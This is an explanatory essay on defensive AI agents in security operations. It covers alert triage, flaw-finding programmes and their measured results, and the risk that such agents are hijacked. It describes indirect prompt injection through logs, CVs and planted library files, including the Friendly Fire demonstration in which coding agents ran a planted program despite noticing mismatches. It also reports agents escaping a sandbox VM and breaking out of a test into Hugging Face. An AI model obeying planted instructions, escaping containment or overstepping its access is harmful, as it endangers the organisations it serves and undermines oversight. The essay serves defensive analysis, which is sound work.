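# AI agents in cyber defence: matching attackers' speed, and the new ways in that the agents create

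## What defensive agents do and how they can fail

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a database or a web service, and acting on the results. Security teams have begun to use defensive agents, which read alerts, search code for flaws, trace intruders through a network and cut them off, all work that people used to do. Attackers use agents too, which is the main argument for defensive ones. The main argument against them is that they have access to the systems they protect, and much of what they read is text that an attacker could have written.

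Most of this work happens in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. SOCs were overloaded before agents arrived. According to MITRE's handbook *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), most organisations generate more data than a SOC can process, and there are too few security professionals to hire. If a SOC cuts its data collection too far to avoid overwhelming its tools and analysts, it may have no record of an intrusion.

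### One alert, from log entry to containment

A hypothetical hospital group has a few thousand laptops, a patient-records system and a small SOC. At two in the morning, an outsider tries one common password on four hundred staff accounts, a technique called password spraying. One attempt succeeds, on a radiology clerk's account. Each attempt leaves a log entry with the time, account name, network address and result. Detection software compares these entries with rules and with each account's usual behaviour, and raises an alert when it finds a suspicious pattern.

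Someone then has to triage the alert, which means deciding whether it is real and urgent. The clerk may just have been working late from a relative's house. If the alert looks real, an analyst investigates which files the account opened, which machines it reached and whether it set up a rule that forwards mail to an outsider. To contain the intrusion, meaning to stop it from spreading, the analyst would disable the clerk's account, revoke its open sessions and isolate her laptop from the network. Agents can now take part at every step.

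| Step | What an agent can do | Access the step requires |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry and alert | Look for patterns that fixed rules miss; suggest better rules | Reading logs and network records |
| Triage | Gather context, label the alert real or false, close the false ones | Reading the alert and its evidence; changing the alert's status |
| Investigation | Query many systems and assemble a timeline | Searching email, laptops, identity and cloud systems |
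| Containment | Propose an action or carry it out | Isolating machines, disabling accounts, revoking credentials |

Microsoft sells a Security Alert Triage Agent that starts automatically when a supported alert appears. Supported alerts include those for an account compromised after a password spray, though Microsoft still labels that part a preview. If the agent judges the alert a false alarm, it marks it as a false positive and resolves it. If it judges the threat real, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. It records its reasons in both cases. For an identity alert like the clerk's, the agent needs two read permissions and the right to manage alerts. For emails that staff report as phishing, it must also read the emails themselves. The documented permissions don't cover locking accounts or isolating machines. But the agent can close alerts, and if it wrongly closes the one about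 the clerk, perhaps nobody will look at it again.

An administrator also has to choose the identity under which the agent works. Microsoft recommends creating a new identity for the agent. The alternative is an existing user account, whose permissions the agent inherits. In both cases Microsoft advises least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. The time limit is awkward for an agent that runs all night, every night. For agents on user accounts, Microsoft suggests a long expiry date, because the agent stops working when its authentication lapses.

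For the later steps, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) indicates what a government agency now considers reasonable. The Directorate, Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber security agency, expects AI to combine alerts, logs and forensic traces into one explanation of an incident. It also expects AI to run several response playbooks (prepared sequences of steps) in parallel at machine speed, while people keep the high-impact decisions. Isolating a working hospital's patient-records server would be a high-impact decision, unlike disabling a clerk's account, which an administrator can undo in a minute.

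Defensive agents also review code. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which an AI tool examines every change that developers submit and detects that a new feature stores user input without checking it first. Conventional checks would probably pass the feature because its syntax is correct and it works, but an attacker could use the gap to insert malicious data.

An agent that only comments on changes needs little more than read access to the code. One that confirms a flaw by triggering it must also run code, preferably in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach. One that repairs the flaw needs write access to the code base. Some coding agents have far more access than any of these tasks requires. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes agents that run on a developer's machine with the same permissions as the signed-in user.

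### Inside the agent

The triage agent at the hospital group would work roughly like this. Ordinary software assembles a text containing the operator's instructions, a description of each available tool, and the alert. The model continues the text with a request, for instance to fetch the clerk's sign-ins for the past month. The software sends the request to the identity system with an agent credential, which is a token, key or account that lets the agent act on other systems. It then adds the result to the text and runs the model again, repeating the cycle until the model produces a verdict instead of another request. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes this pattern as a loop of thought, action and observation.

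The model only takes in text and puts out text. The agent can do whatever its tools and credential allow, and the text determines which of those things it does in a given run. Its steps can differ from one run to the next even when the task is the same. Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, concludes that the traditional list of allowed and forbidden actions may not be enough, and that a person or a system should judge the likely consequences of an action before the agent takes it.

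The model receives the operator's instructions and the contents of the log as a single stream of text. Older software had a similar problem, called SQL injection. A website might build a command in the database language SQL by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who typed a fragment of a command could get the database to run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the visitor's text as a command.

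David C, writing as a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models do not separate instructions from data. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes the two. Developers can label the data, train the model to prioritise genuine instructions, or try to detect attacks. But he thinks these methods add a distinction to a technology that does not make one itself, and that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

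Prompt injection is text that arrives as data but that a model treats as an instruction. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system, such as a public chatbot on the hospital group's website. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in content that the model reads later, and the victim is the person who runs the agent. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model may do so.

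Defensive agents are exposed mainly to the indirect form, because a large part of their job is reading untrusted content (any text or file that an outsider could have written or altered). This includes emails, third-party code and, less obviously, logs. When the intruder tried four hundred accounts, the log recorded the account names as the intruder entered them, so an outsider wrote part of the log. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore advises safeguards whenever an organisation feeds logs into an AI system.

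### The confused deputy

Planted text does harm because the agent has authority that the text's writer lacks. Computer scientists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a short paper that tells what Hardy calls a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

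Tymshare's staff gave their compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, permission to write to its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user supplied the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write to that directory.

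Hardy could not trace the fault to any line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler an additional permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user who started it and its own standing permission, and could not specify which one it was using for a particular file. Hardy's solution was a capability, a token that both identifies the output file and authorises writing to it. The user gives this token to the compiler, so the compiler never needs its own authority to act for the user.

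The parallel with agents is close. An agent that only summarises alerts may be harmless, but the same agent with the same model becomes dangerous when someone adds a tool for disabling accounts. The remedy works less well for agents. David C accepts that programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, but calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", a risk that designers can reduce but not remove. Hardy's compiler could have kept the two authorities apart once someone gave it the means, whereas a model that reads the operator's instructions and the intruder's in one stream may not reliably distinguish them.

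Such misuse is also hard to spot afterwards. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, includes a scenario about a purchasing agent with wide access to finance systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log shows a trusted agent taking actions it was permitted to take.

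### Attackers' agents, misconfigured agents and hijacked agents

People often call "AI agents" a threat to an organisation without saying whose agents they mean. At the hospital group, the phrase could refer to any of three situations.

The intruder who sprayed the passwords may have been using an agent. It would run on the intruder's own computers, perhaps with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it. An attacker's agent starts with no access rights inside the hospital group and has to find a flaw or steal a password to get any. The hospital group cannot control how the agent works, so its defenders can only patch, watch and respond, as they would against a human intruder, though possibly with much less time.

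A misconfigured agent, one whose operator has given it wrong or excessive access, tools or network reach, can cause harm without an attacker. If IT staff in a hurry connect the triage agent to an existing administrator's account, it could misread a routine job as an attack and disable the account through which the laboratory sends results to the wards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list several causes of misconfiguration, including permissions that are too broad from the start, roles that an agent inherits by accident, and checks that run only when the agent starts up. They treat unintended behaviour as a separate risk. For example, an agent told to keep a server running might switch off security updates to avoid restarts, using only the permissions its task required. In practice, misconfiguration and unintended behaviour will sometimes be hard to tell apart.

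In the remaining case, the settings may be sensible. The intruder enters a sentence in the account-name field of a failed sign-in, saying that these attempts are part of an authorised test. The triage agent reads the log, believes the sentence and closes the alert. The agent has been hijacked, meaning that an outsider has steered it into serving the outsider's aim with its own permissions. If a hijacked agent can run commands, as a code-review agent often can, the intruder may gain remote code execution, which is the ability to run a program of their choice on someone else's machine.

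Attackers can also steal an agent's credentials, which is simpler because they can then act as the agent directly, without having to manipulate its model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal credentials when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them poorly.

The repair depends on whether the agent had excessive permissions or was hijacked. An administrator can correct excessive permissions without knowing anything about language models. Hijacking exploits a property of the model itself, so correct permissions limit the damage but don't prevent the deception. The two faults also do more damage together. A sentence planted in a log that gets a well-configured agent to close one alert could get an agent with an administrator's account to disable the whole security operations centre's access.

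### The shared attack surface

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an attack surface in its glossary of security terms as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Attackers' and defenders' agents work on the same attack surface in two senses.

Defenders' and attackers' agents probe the same systems. If a hospital group sets an agent to search its booking website for flaws, the agent looks for the same things an intruder's agent would, and whichever side finds a flaw first has a head start. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that identifying vulnerabilities does not by itself strengthen security, so a finding is worth little to the defender until someone acts on it. It gives the example of an AI model that links a harmless-looking misconfiguration, an excessive permission and a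 minor software flaw into a workable route through a network. Knowing that route is as useful to an intruder as to the staff who have to close it.

In the other sense, the defender's agent is itself part of the attack surface. When the hospital group installed it, the agent's tools, memory, data sources and credentials became new points where an outsider can try to enter or affect the system.

### Three positions

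Some people would deploy defensive agents widely, because defenders without agents may fall behind attackers who have them. Others would keep agents away from untrusted content, at least when the agents can take actions, because nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore a planted instruction. A middle position is to deploy agents, assume they will sometimes be fooled, and limit in advance what a fooled agent can do.

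Official advice on defensive agents is mixed. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote in July that agentic AI could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders", but warned in the same statement of prompt injection and cascading failures. Two months earlier, it and its partners had advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Some defensive work, such as containing an intrusion in a hospital, hardly fits that description.

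The positions differ on several factual questions. One is how much speed helps, and in particular whether a faster defender can respond within the breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first foothold and the first move to another machine. Others are how easily outsiders can hijack agents in practice, and whether failures come mostly from the models or from ordinary mistakes with credentials and configuration. The positions also rest on different assumptions about whether a person can usefully supervise an agent that acts in seconds.

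## The case for meeting attackers' agents with defenders' agents

People who want to deploy defensive agents widely and soon point out that a good attack used to take a skilled person weeks or months, and that few people have the skill. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that most defences depend on this shortage. Attackers either spent their experts' time on a few valuable targets or ran generic tools against thousands of others, so most organisations could assume that nobody would study their systems in particular.

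### Cheap attempts and tailored attacks

A criminal who wants money will attempt a break-in when the chance of success multiplied by the payoff exceeds the cost. Suppose a break-in at the hospital group would earn $20,000. If each attempt takes $10,000 of a specialist's time, half of them must succeed for the criminal to break even. If an agent can make an attempt for $20, one success in a thousand is enough. These figures are made up, but they show why Zhuo and colleagues think an agent can be a serious threat without being an expert hacker. They assume an attacker who wants the largest total profit from many victims and doesn't care which ones, so failed attempts and hallucinated findings cost the attacker little.

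Working out how to exploit a flaw takes about the same effort whether the program has a hundred users or ten million, so attackers have concentrated on common programs. Zhuo and colleagues expect cheap agents to make less common programs worth attacking too, which could include a booking website that a local contractor built for the hospital group. From there an intruder can move towards more sensitive systems. They also expect attackers to tailor their attacks more closely to each victim after breaking in. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, treats all victims alike because a person takes too long to read one victim's documents and find the most damaging secret, but an agent could read them all.

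AI companies try to prevent misuse by filtering training data, training models to refuse, and screening their outputs. Zhuo and colleagues argue that these safeguards fail once attackers control the model. An attacker with an open-weight model can retrain it cheaply until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot update the safeguards on that copy afterwards.

Much of this is a forecast. Zhuo and colleagues consider whether attackers will adopt agents slowly, since real intrusions demand stealth and reliability, but respond that early phishing kits were unreliable and still made money. In the test scores they collected in February 2026, the best agents scored 55% on CyBench, a set of hacking-competition problems, but only 28.9% on CyberGym, where an agent has to trigger known flaws in large software projects. Four months later, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), an announcement of new tools for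 defenders, reported a CyberGym score of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which the company restricts to vetted defenders. OpenAI measured this score itself, and the test conditions may have differed. Still, after such a large jump, it would be risky to assume that attackers' agents will stay weak.

### Attacking one's own systems first

Defenders hold the source code, its change history, the network map and the logs. An intruder usually has to work these out from outside. If an agent can find a flaw for either side, the defender can run it earlier and with better information. The advantage is much smaller for open-source software, because anyone can read the code.

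Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to have agents that exploit flaws in the defenders' own systems, as human penetration testers do now, because defenders can't learn from a list of flaws how an attack would proceed. Building these agents would require better tests, since current ones leave out steps such as chaining several exploits. Developers would then train the agents on simulated attacks, where a computer can check whether an exploit worked, instead of relying on workflows written by experts. To limit misuse, Zhuo and colleagues would confine the attacking agents to audited cyber ranges, which are isolated replicas of real networks. Only the attacking agents' output, such as suggested patches and tests, would go to separate agents that can defend but not attack.

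OpenAI made a similar recommendation after its own agents left a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 advised organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, and to continuously run attacking agents of their own to check their "security invariants", conditions that must always hold. At the hospital group, one invariant might be that no laptop on a ward can reach the patient-records database directly. If a technician opened such a route for a weekend migration and forgot to close it, a yearly penetration test could miss it for months, but an agent that tries the connection every night should find it by morning.

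The two proposals differ on where the attacking agent works. OpenAI would have it test the production environment, while Zhuo and colleagues would keep it in a replica, which wouldn't contain the technician's forgotten route unless somebody copied that too. A replica also contains the agent only if the agent can't break out. In *From the maintainers*, Trail of Bits, a security company that works with OpenAI, mentions a test in which engineers asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine of the kind used to sandbox agents, and it did so three times.

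### Measured results on alert triage

More attacks would also mean more evidence to read, and SOCs were already collecting more than they could process before agents arrived. Several studies have measured whether agents help with this, though vendors were involved in the two that tested human analysts.

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested Microsoft's agent for emails that staff report as phishing. Analysts who worked with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many true positives per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. The trial was controlled, but Bono works for Microsoft, so these are a vendor's figures. Part of the gain came from the order of the queue, because an analyst who sees the likeliest attacks first will find more of them per minute even without reading any email faster. The analysts also spent 53% more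 time on malicious emails, and they did not simply approve the agent's verdict when it called an email malicious. For an alert like the radiology clerk's, however, the worse mistake is calling a real attack harmless.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, tested software from the company Dropzone AI. Its report *Beyond the Hype* (2025) says that analysts with the software finished investigations 45–61% faster and with 22–29% higher accuracy than analysts without it. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 148 practitioners to work with Dropzone AI or with standard Amazon and Microsoft tools. Each practitioner investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to cloud storage and one about failed sign-ins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords. IT Brief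 New Zealand reports that the researchers scored the answers against ideal responses from experts, and that Dropzone AI supported the project but, by the Alliance's account, did not influence its findings.

Both groups in that study worked on escalated alerts, where a person has to validate a malicious finding. The study therefore provides little evidence about dismissing false alarms, which is most of what a tired analyst would want an agent to do. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate incidents on their own, covers both kinds of alert. Over ten runs, the agent recognised 97.1% of 475 real attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of 319 false alarms. The paper cites operational data in which experienced analysts typically catch 85–90% of real attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. Those analysts worked on different cases and under time pressure, so the comparison is loose.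 In the brute-force category, the closest to the clerk's password spray, the agent caught 99.3% of attacks but dismissed only 61% of false alarms.

In *SIR-Bench*, real attacks make up about 60% of the cases, a far higher share than a SOC would expect on an ordinary night. Suppose the hospital group gets 1,000 alerts in a night and ten are real. At its overall rates, the agent would pass on nearly all ten, along with about 260 false ones. The analysts would have roughly a quarter as many alerts to read, but more than 95% of those would be false.

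Simulated cases also leave out much of what analysts know. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers spent about fourteen months in a large university's SOC, building an AI companion and watching 10 to 20 student analysts and a few full-time staff. They observed that triage takes local knowledge of the organisation's systems, users and recurring alerts, as well as formal procedures. At the hospital group, an experienced analyst may know that the radiology department changes shifts at two in the morning. An agent won't have this information unless somebody has written it down where the agent can read it.

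### Flaws found, confirmed and patched

Agents that search code have produced much larger numbers, but the numbers measure different things. A model first reports a candidate flaw. Someone then has to reproduce it to confirm it is real, and someone has to write a patch, which makes users safer only after they install it.

In August 2025, DARPA, a research agency of the US military, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge as a controlled test. Seven teams built autonomous systems to find and patch flaws in 54 million lines of code, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Because they had planted the flaws, the organisers could count how many the systems missed, which is impossible with ordinary software. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal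 a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. CyberScoop reported that all 11 were in Java code and that the systems patched none of the six unplanted flaws in C.

Google has used similar agents on its own products. Techzine reported in 2025 that Google's threat analysts saw signs that attackers were preparing to exploit a flaw, but the analysts could not find it. Google's flaw-finding agent, Big Sleep, then located it in the database engine SQLite. Google called this the first time an AI agent had directly prevented attackers from exploiting a flaw. Its patching agent, CodeMender, contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

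Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases, more than in the previous 23 releases combined, and that language models now draft candidate fixes for most vulnerabilities. The total includes bugs reported by outside researchers, so the agents didn't find all of them. Google also scans new code before release, which stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users in May 2026. This is perhaps the clearest example of a defender using its own access to search first, because an outside attacker can't exploit a flaw that never ships.

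The largest programme is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and gave about 50 organisations access to the model Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. It doesn't break that total down into confirmed and patched flaws, though it says that Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

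Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By the May update, the model had rated 6,202 candidates as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 flaws of that severity to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. A later dashboard by Anthropic (2026) counts flaws of every severity, including those found by its other Claude models. On 2 November it showed 37,966 candidates, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings, and maintainers had patched 629. But 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside firm's review, so some may be false alarms.

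Outsiders have questioned these figures. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for a company that sells vulnerability data, Garrity (2026) checked the project's public ledger about five months after the launch and counted 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity also cited the experience of Daniel Stenberg of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, where Mythos reported one real vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. Five findings are too few to overturn a confirmation rate above 90%. But Anthropic acknowledges that its rate includes real bugs that a maintainer may decline to fix, for instance because no attacker could reach them, so a maintainer's count of useful reports will be lower.

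OpenAI's Daybreak programme has put more emphasis on repairs. In June 2026 the company said that its tool Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases, that human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and that software had judged over 500,000 more to be fixed. These vendor figures don't show how many findings were genuine. Patch the Planet, Daybreak's programme for open-source projects, pays security engineers to work with maintainers. Engineers from Trail of Bits check every finding before a maintainer sees it, because the models still produce many false positives, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week the engineers submitted 64 patches and filed 51 issues across 19 projects. By early November the company had counted 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases, with 679 patches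 written and 472 accepted.

| Programme and date | Found | Confirmed | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, planted flaws (August 2025) | 54 of 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Codex Security (June 2026) | No figure | No figure | Over 70,000 by human count |
| Chrome, two releases (July 2026) | No figure | No figure | 1,072, from all sources |
| Anthropic's open-source scans (2 November 2026) | 37,966 candidates | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed | 629 |
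| Patch the Planet (early November 2026) | 2,055 reported | Engineers review each one | 472 accepted |

### The maintainers' backlog

The main objection to using agents to search for flaws is that it may help attackers, because maintainers cannot fix flaws as fast as agents find them. Many open-source projects depend on very few people. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard finding that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. Anthropic says several maintainers have told it they are severely short of capacity, and some have asked it to report flaws more slowly.

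The backlog has grown since. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings of all severities, of which maintainers had patched 97, or about 6%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. By November, the patched share had doubled to about 12%, but the number of findings without a known patch had risen from about 1,500 to almost 4,500, although the later count covers more models.

In June, Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic said this was partly because it was still early. By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives maintainers 90 days before publishing it, and withholds details in the meantime to protect users. Anthropic also said that it misses some patches that maintainers release quietly, and conceded that its reports were adding to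 the load on an overloaded system.

The 90 days for the May reports ended in August, so the early date no longer explains the gap between reports and patches. Even if all 629 patches known in November had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only about 40% of those reports. Some of the rest will have been false alarms or bugs not worth fixing.

Delays also occur before reports reach maintainers. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 reports through that route, so up to about 4,100 confirmed flaws may not yet have been reported to anyone who could fix them. Anthropic attributes such delays to limited capacity.

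Whether a backlog helps attackers depends on whether they can find the same flaws. Anthropic doesn't publish a finding's details while the disclosure window is open, so attackers can't read its list. Supporters of wide deployment add that the flaws exist whether or not defenders look for them, and that attackers will soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. Garrity found some evidence that other people do find the same flaws. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the findings in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. This supports the case for searching early, since keeping quiet about a flaw doesn't stop others from finding it. It also makes delay more dangerous, because an attacker may find a confirmed flaw during the months it waits to be reported.

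Supporters propose paying for repairs as well as searches. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for public services, open-source maintainers and others with small budgets. Google and other donors have given $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers handle vulnerability reports. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 23% of the issues Patch the Planet reported, about twice the share for Anthropic's scans, which suggests that having engineers write patches helps. The comparison is rough because Patch the Planet works with projects that agreed to take part. Several maintainers praised its reports in comments that Trail of Bits published, but one added that getting through them all would take a while.

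The backlog is less of a problem where one organisation finds the flaw, owns the code and ships the repair. Anthropic says that customers used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and it attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code. Google's Chrome team also fixes its own code. The argument for fast adoption is stronger for companies that maintain their own software than for volunteers who receive reports from other people's agents.

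A patch can also expose the flaw it fixes. Chrome's code is public, so attackers can study a fix and work out the flaw before users install the new version. Google says a fix in its main code typically takes weeks to reach most users, and it is testing two security releases a week to shorten that delay for serious flaws. Google needs a day or two to triage a newly found flaw and to write, test and release a fix, but then has to wait for people to restart their browsers.

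The hospital group writes little software but has to test and install other organisations' patches, which are increasing in number. According to Anthropic, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic advises organisations to install patches faster and to strengthen protections that don't depend on any single patch, such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity at sign-in and thorough logs. The hospital group's staff would still have to find time to restart machines that patients depend on.

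## The case that defensive agents give attackers a way in

An agent that searches open-source code for flaws reads text that strangers wrote, often on a machine where it can also run commands. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, argue that this combination may leave an organisation less secure than it was without the agent. In their demonstration *Friendly Fire*, published on 8 July 2026, they asked two popular coding agents to test a library's security, and the agents ran a program they had planted there. They object to a US executive order of June 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a security standard proposed by the software company Palantir because they think all three hurry organisations into using defensive agents without weighing this risk.

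### The Friendly Fire demonstration

Milanov and Khlaaf ran the two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in modes called auto mode and auto-review. In these modes a classifier, itself an AI model, approves each command unless it judges the command risky. Both companies offer the modes for long tasks in which users don't want to approve every step, as a safer choice than letting the agent run everything. The researchers installed the agents on Linux without plugins or special settings.

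They chose the library geopy, free Python code that looks up map coordinates. The hospital group's booking website might use it to find the clinic nearest to a patient. They added files to a copy of geopy and gave each agent a one-line request to test its security. The agent read the files, concluded that the planted program was part of the review, and ran it without asking anyone. If the program had been malicious, an attacker would have had remote code execution on the machine.

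| Model | Agent and versions | What else the researchers observed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code (2.1.116 to 2.1.199, four versions across the Claude models) | They wrote the attack for this model. When they asked it directly, it found no prompt injection. |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | In some runs it identified the planted files as foreign to geopy, but ran the program anyway. |
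| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | In some runs it recognised that the program did not match its supposed source code, but ran it anyway. |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex (0.142.4) | When they asked it directly, it found no prompt injection. |

The attack worked on the other three models without any changes, so an attacker might not need to know which agent a victim uses.

The planted text presented the program as one of the project's routine security checks and never openly told the agent to do harm. Other files made the program look harmless. Because the agent's task was to test security, running a security check seemed a sensible step. Cruder attempts are less successful. The maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing library, hid an instruction telling agents to delete code. Claude Code caught it, but some other agents did not.

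A human reviewer who trusted the documentation might have run the program too, but would probably have stopped after finding that it did not match its source code. Opus 4.8 found the mismatch and did not stop. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, which sells AI security products, thinks a more capable agent may simply be better at carrying out whatever instructions it receives, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*.

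An attacker could plant such files in a library they run or in a trusted one they break into. Attackers broke into PyTorch Lightning, a library for training AI models, in April 2026. Many organisations install library updates automatically, and a cautious one might have an agent inspect each update first. Milanov and Khlaaf point out that this inspection would set off their attack.

The researchers' evidence has limits. They repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but gave no success rate. They stopped once the program had run, and did not try to escape from a sandbox or move to another machine. They also did not say clearly whether Codex's own sandbox was on. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported that the program ran directly on the host machine, and that nobody had reported such an attack outside the laboratory. The attack fell outside both companies' vulnerability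 disclosure policies, but the researchers informed them anyway.

### The recommendation

Milanov and Khlaaf advise against using any AI agent, for coding or anything else, to take in untrusted data if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The agent can run arbitrary code.
- The agent has access to security-critical environments, including its host machine, configuration files and remote services.
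- An automated pipeline processes the agent's output without sanitising it, meaning without removing anything harmful.
- The output informs security decisions or safety-critical ones.

They address this to organisations that, like the hospital group, have safety-critical operations and rely on open-source libraries or outside data. They also discourage having a person approve each action if staff work under time pressure, because people who see many requests stop reading them carefully. The AI Now Institute's accompanying policy brief goes further and advises against using agents at all in cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure.

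The recommendation covers much more than the demonstration tested. The hospital group's triage agent runs no code, but it reads account names that an intruder typed, and its verdict determines whether anyone looks at an alert. The last condition therefore excludes it, even if an analyst has the final say. An agent could still review code that the hospital's own staff wrote, if that code included no outside libraries. Analysts who already had too much to read would have to take back most of the reading.

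*Friendly Fire* directly shows only the danger of letting an agent run code. The other conditions follow from a more general argument, which David C also makes, that language models do not reliably separate instructions from data. That argument plausibly applies to a triage agent too, but the demonstration provides little evidence of how often one would fail.

Anthropic similarly warns in the documentation for its *claude-code-security-review* tool, which checks proposed code changes for flaws, that the tool is not hardened against prompt injection and should be used only on trusted changes. This advice excludes untrusted changes, which a security team presumably has the most to gain from checking.

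### When an agent that can be hijacked is worth having

A defensive agent can be worth having even if attackers sometimes hijack it. It brings a net benefit if

*losses prevented > probability of hijack × damage the agent's access allows*

where each term covers the same period and compares having the agent with doing without it. Suppose the hospital group's triage agent would prevent $200,000 of losses a year by catching intrusions earlier. If it works through an administrator's account and a hijack would cost $5 million, the agent is worth having only if the yearly probability of a hijack is below 4%. If it can only read and close alerts, and a hijack would cost $150,000, the agent is worth having even if somebody hijacks it once every year. These figures are invented, and the formula leaves out the agent's price and its unprompted mistakes. Real values are hard to find for any of the terms.

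Nobody has measured the losses that defensive agents prevent. The programmes that search for flaws count findings and patches, and the triage studies count correct verdicts, but neither measures how many break-ins were prevented. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) comes somewhat closer, though still in laboratory tests, by comparing how well AI attacks and AI repairs do in five software environments and checking whether further attacks defeat the repairs. A repair that stops the original exploit may still fail against the next one, so a count of patches can overstate the protection.

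Milanov and Khlaaf suspect that the benefit is small, because they regard AI companies' claims about attackers' agents as unproven. That view became harder to defend within days, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident shows that agents can carry out a serious intrusion, but not how often criminals use them, because these agents came from OpenAI's own test.

The probability of a hijack per year, which a buyer needs to know, is also unknown. Researchers have measured success rates per attempt, but the yearly probability also depends on how often attackers try. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one in a thousand attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since a trick that fails once will often fail again, but attackers can also learn from failures.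 Milanov and Khlaaf note that an attacker can test an attack on the same model, see which parts it flags as unsafe, and change those.

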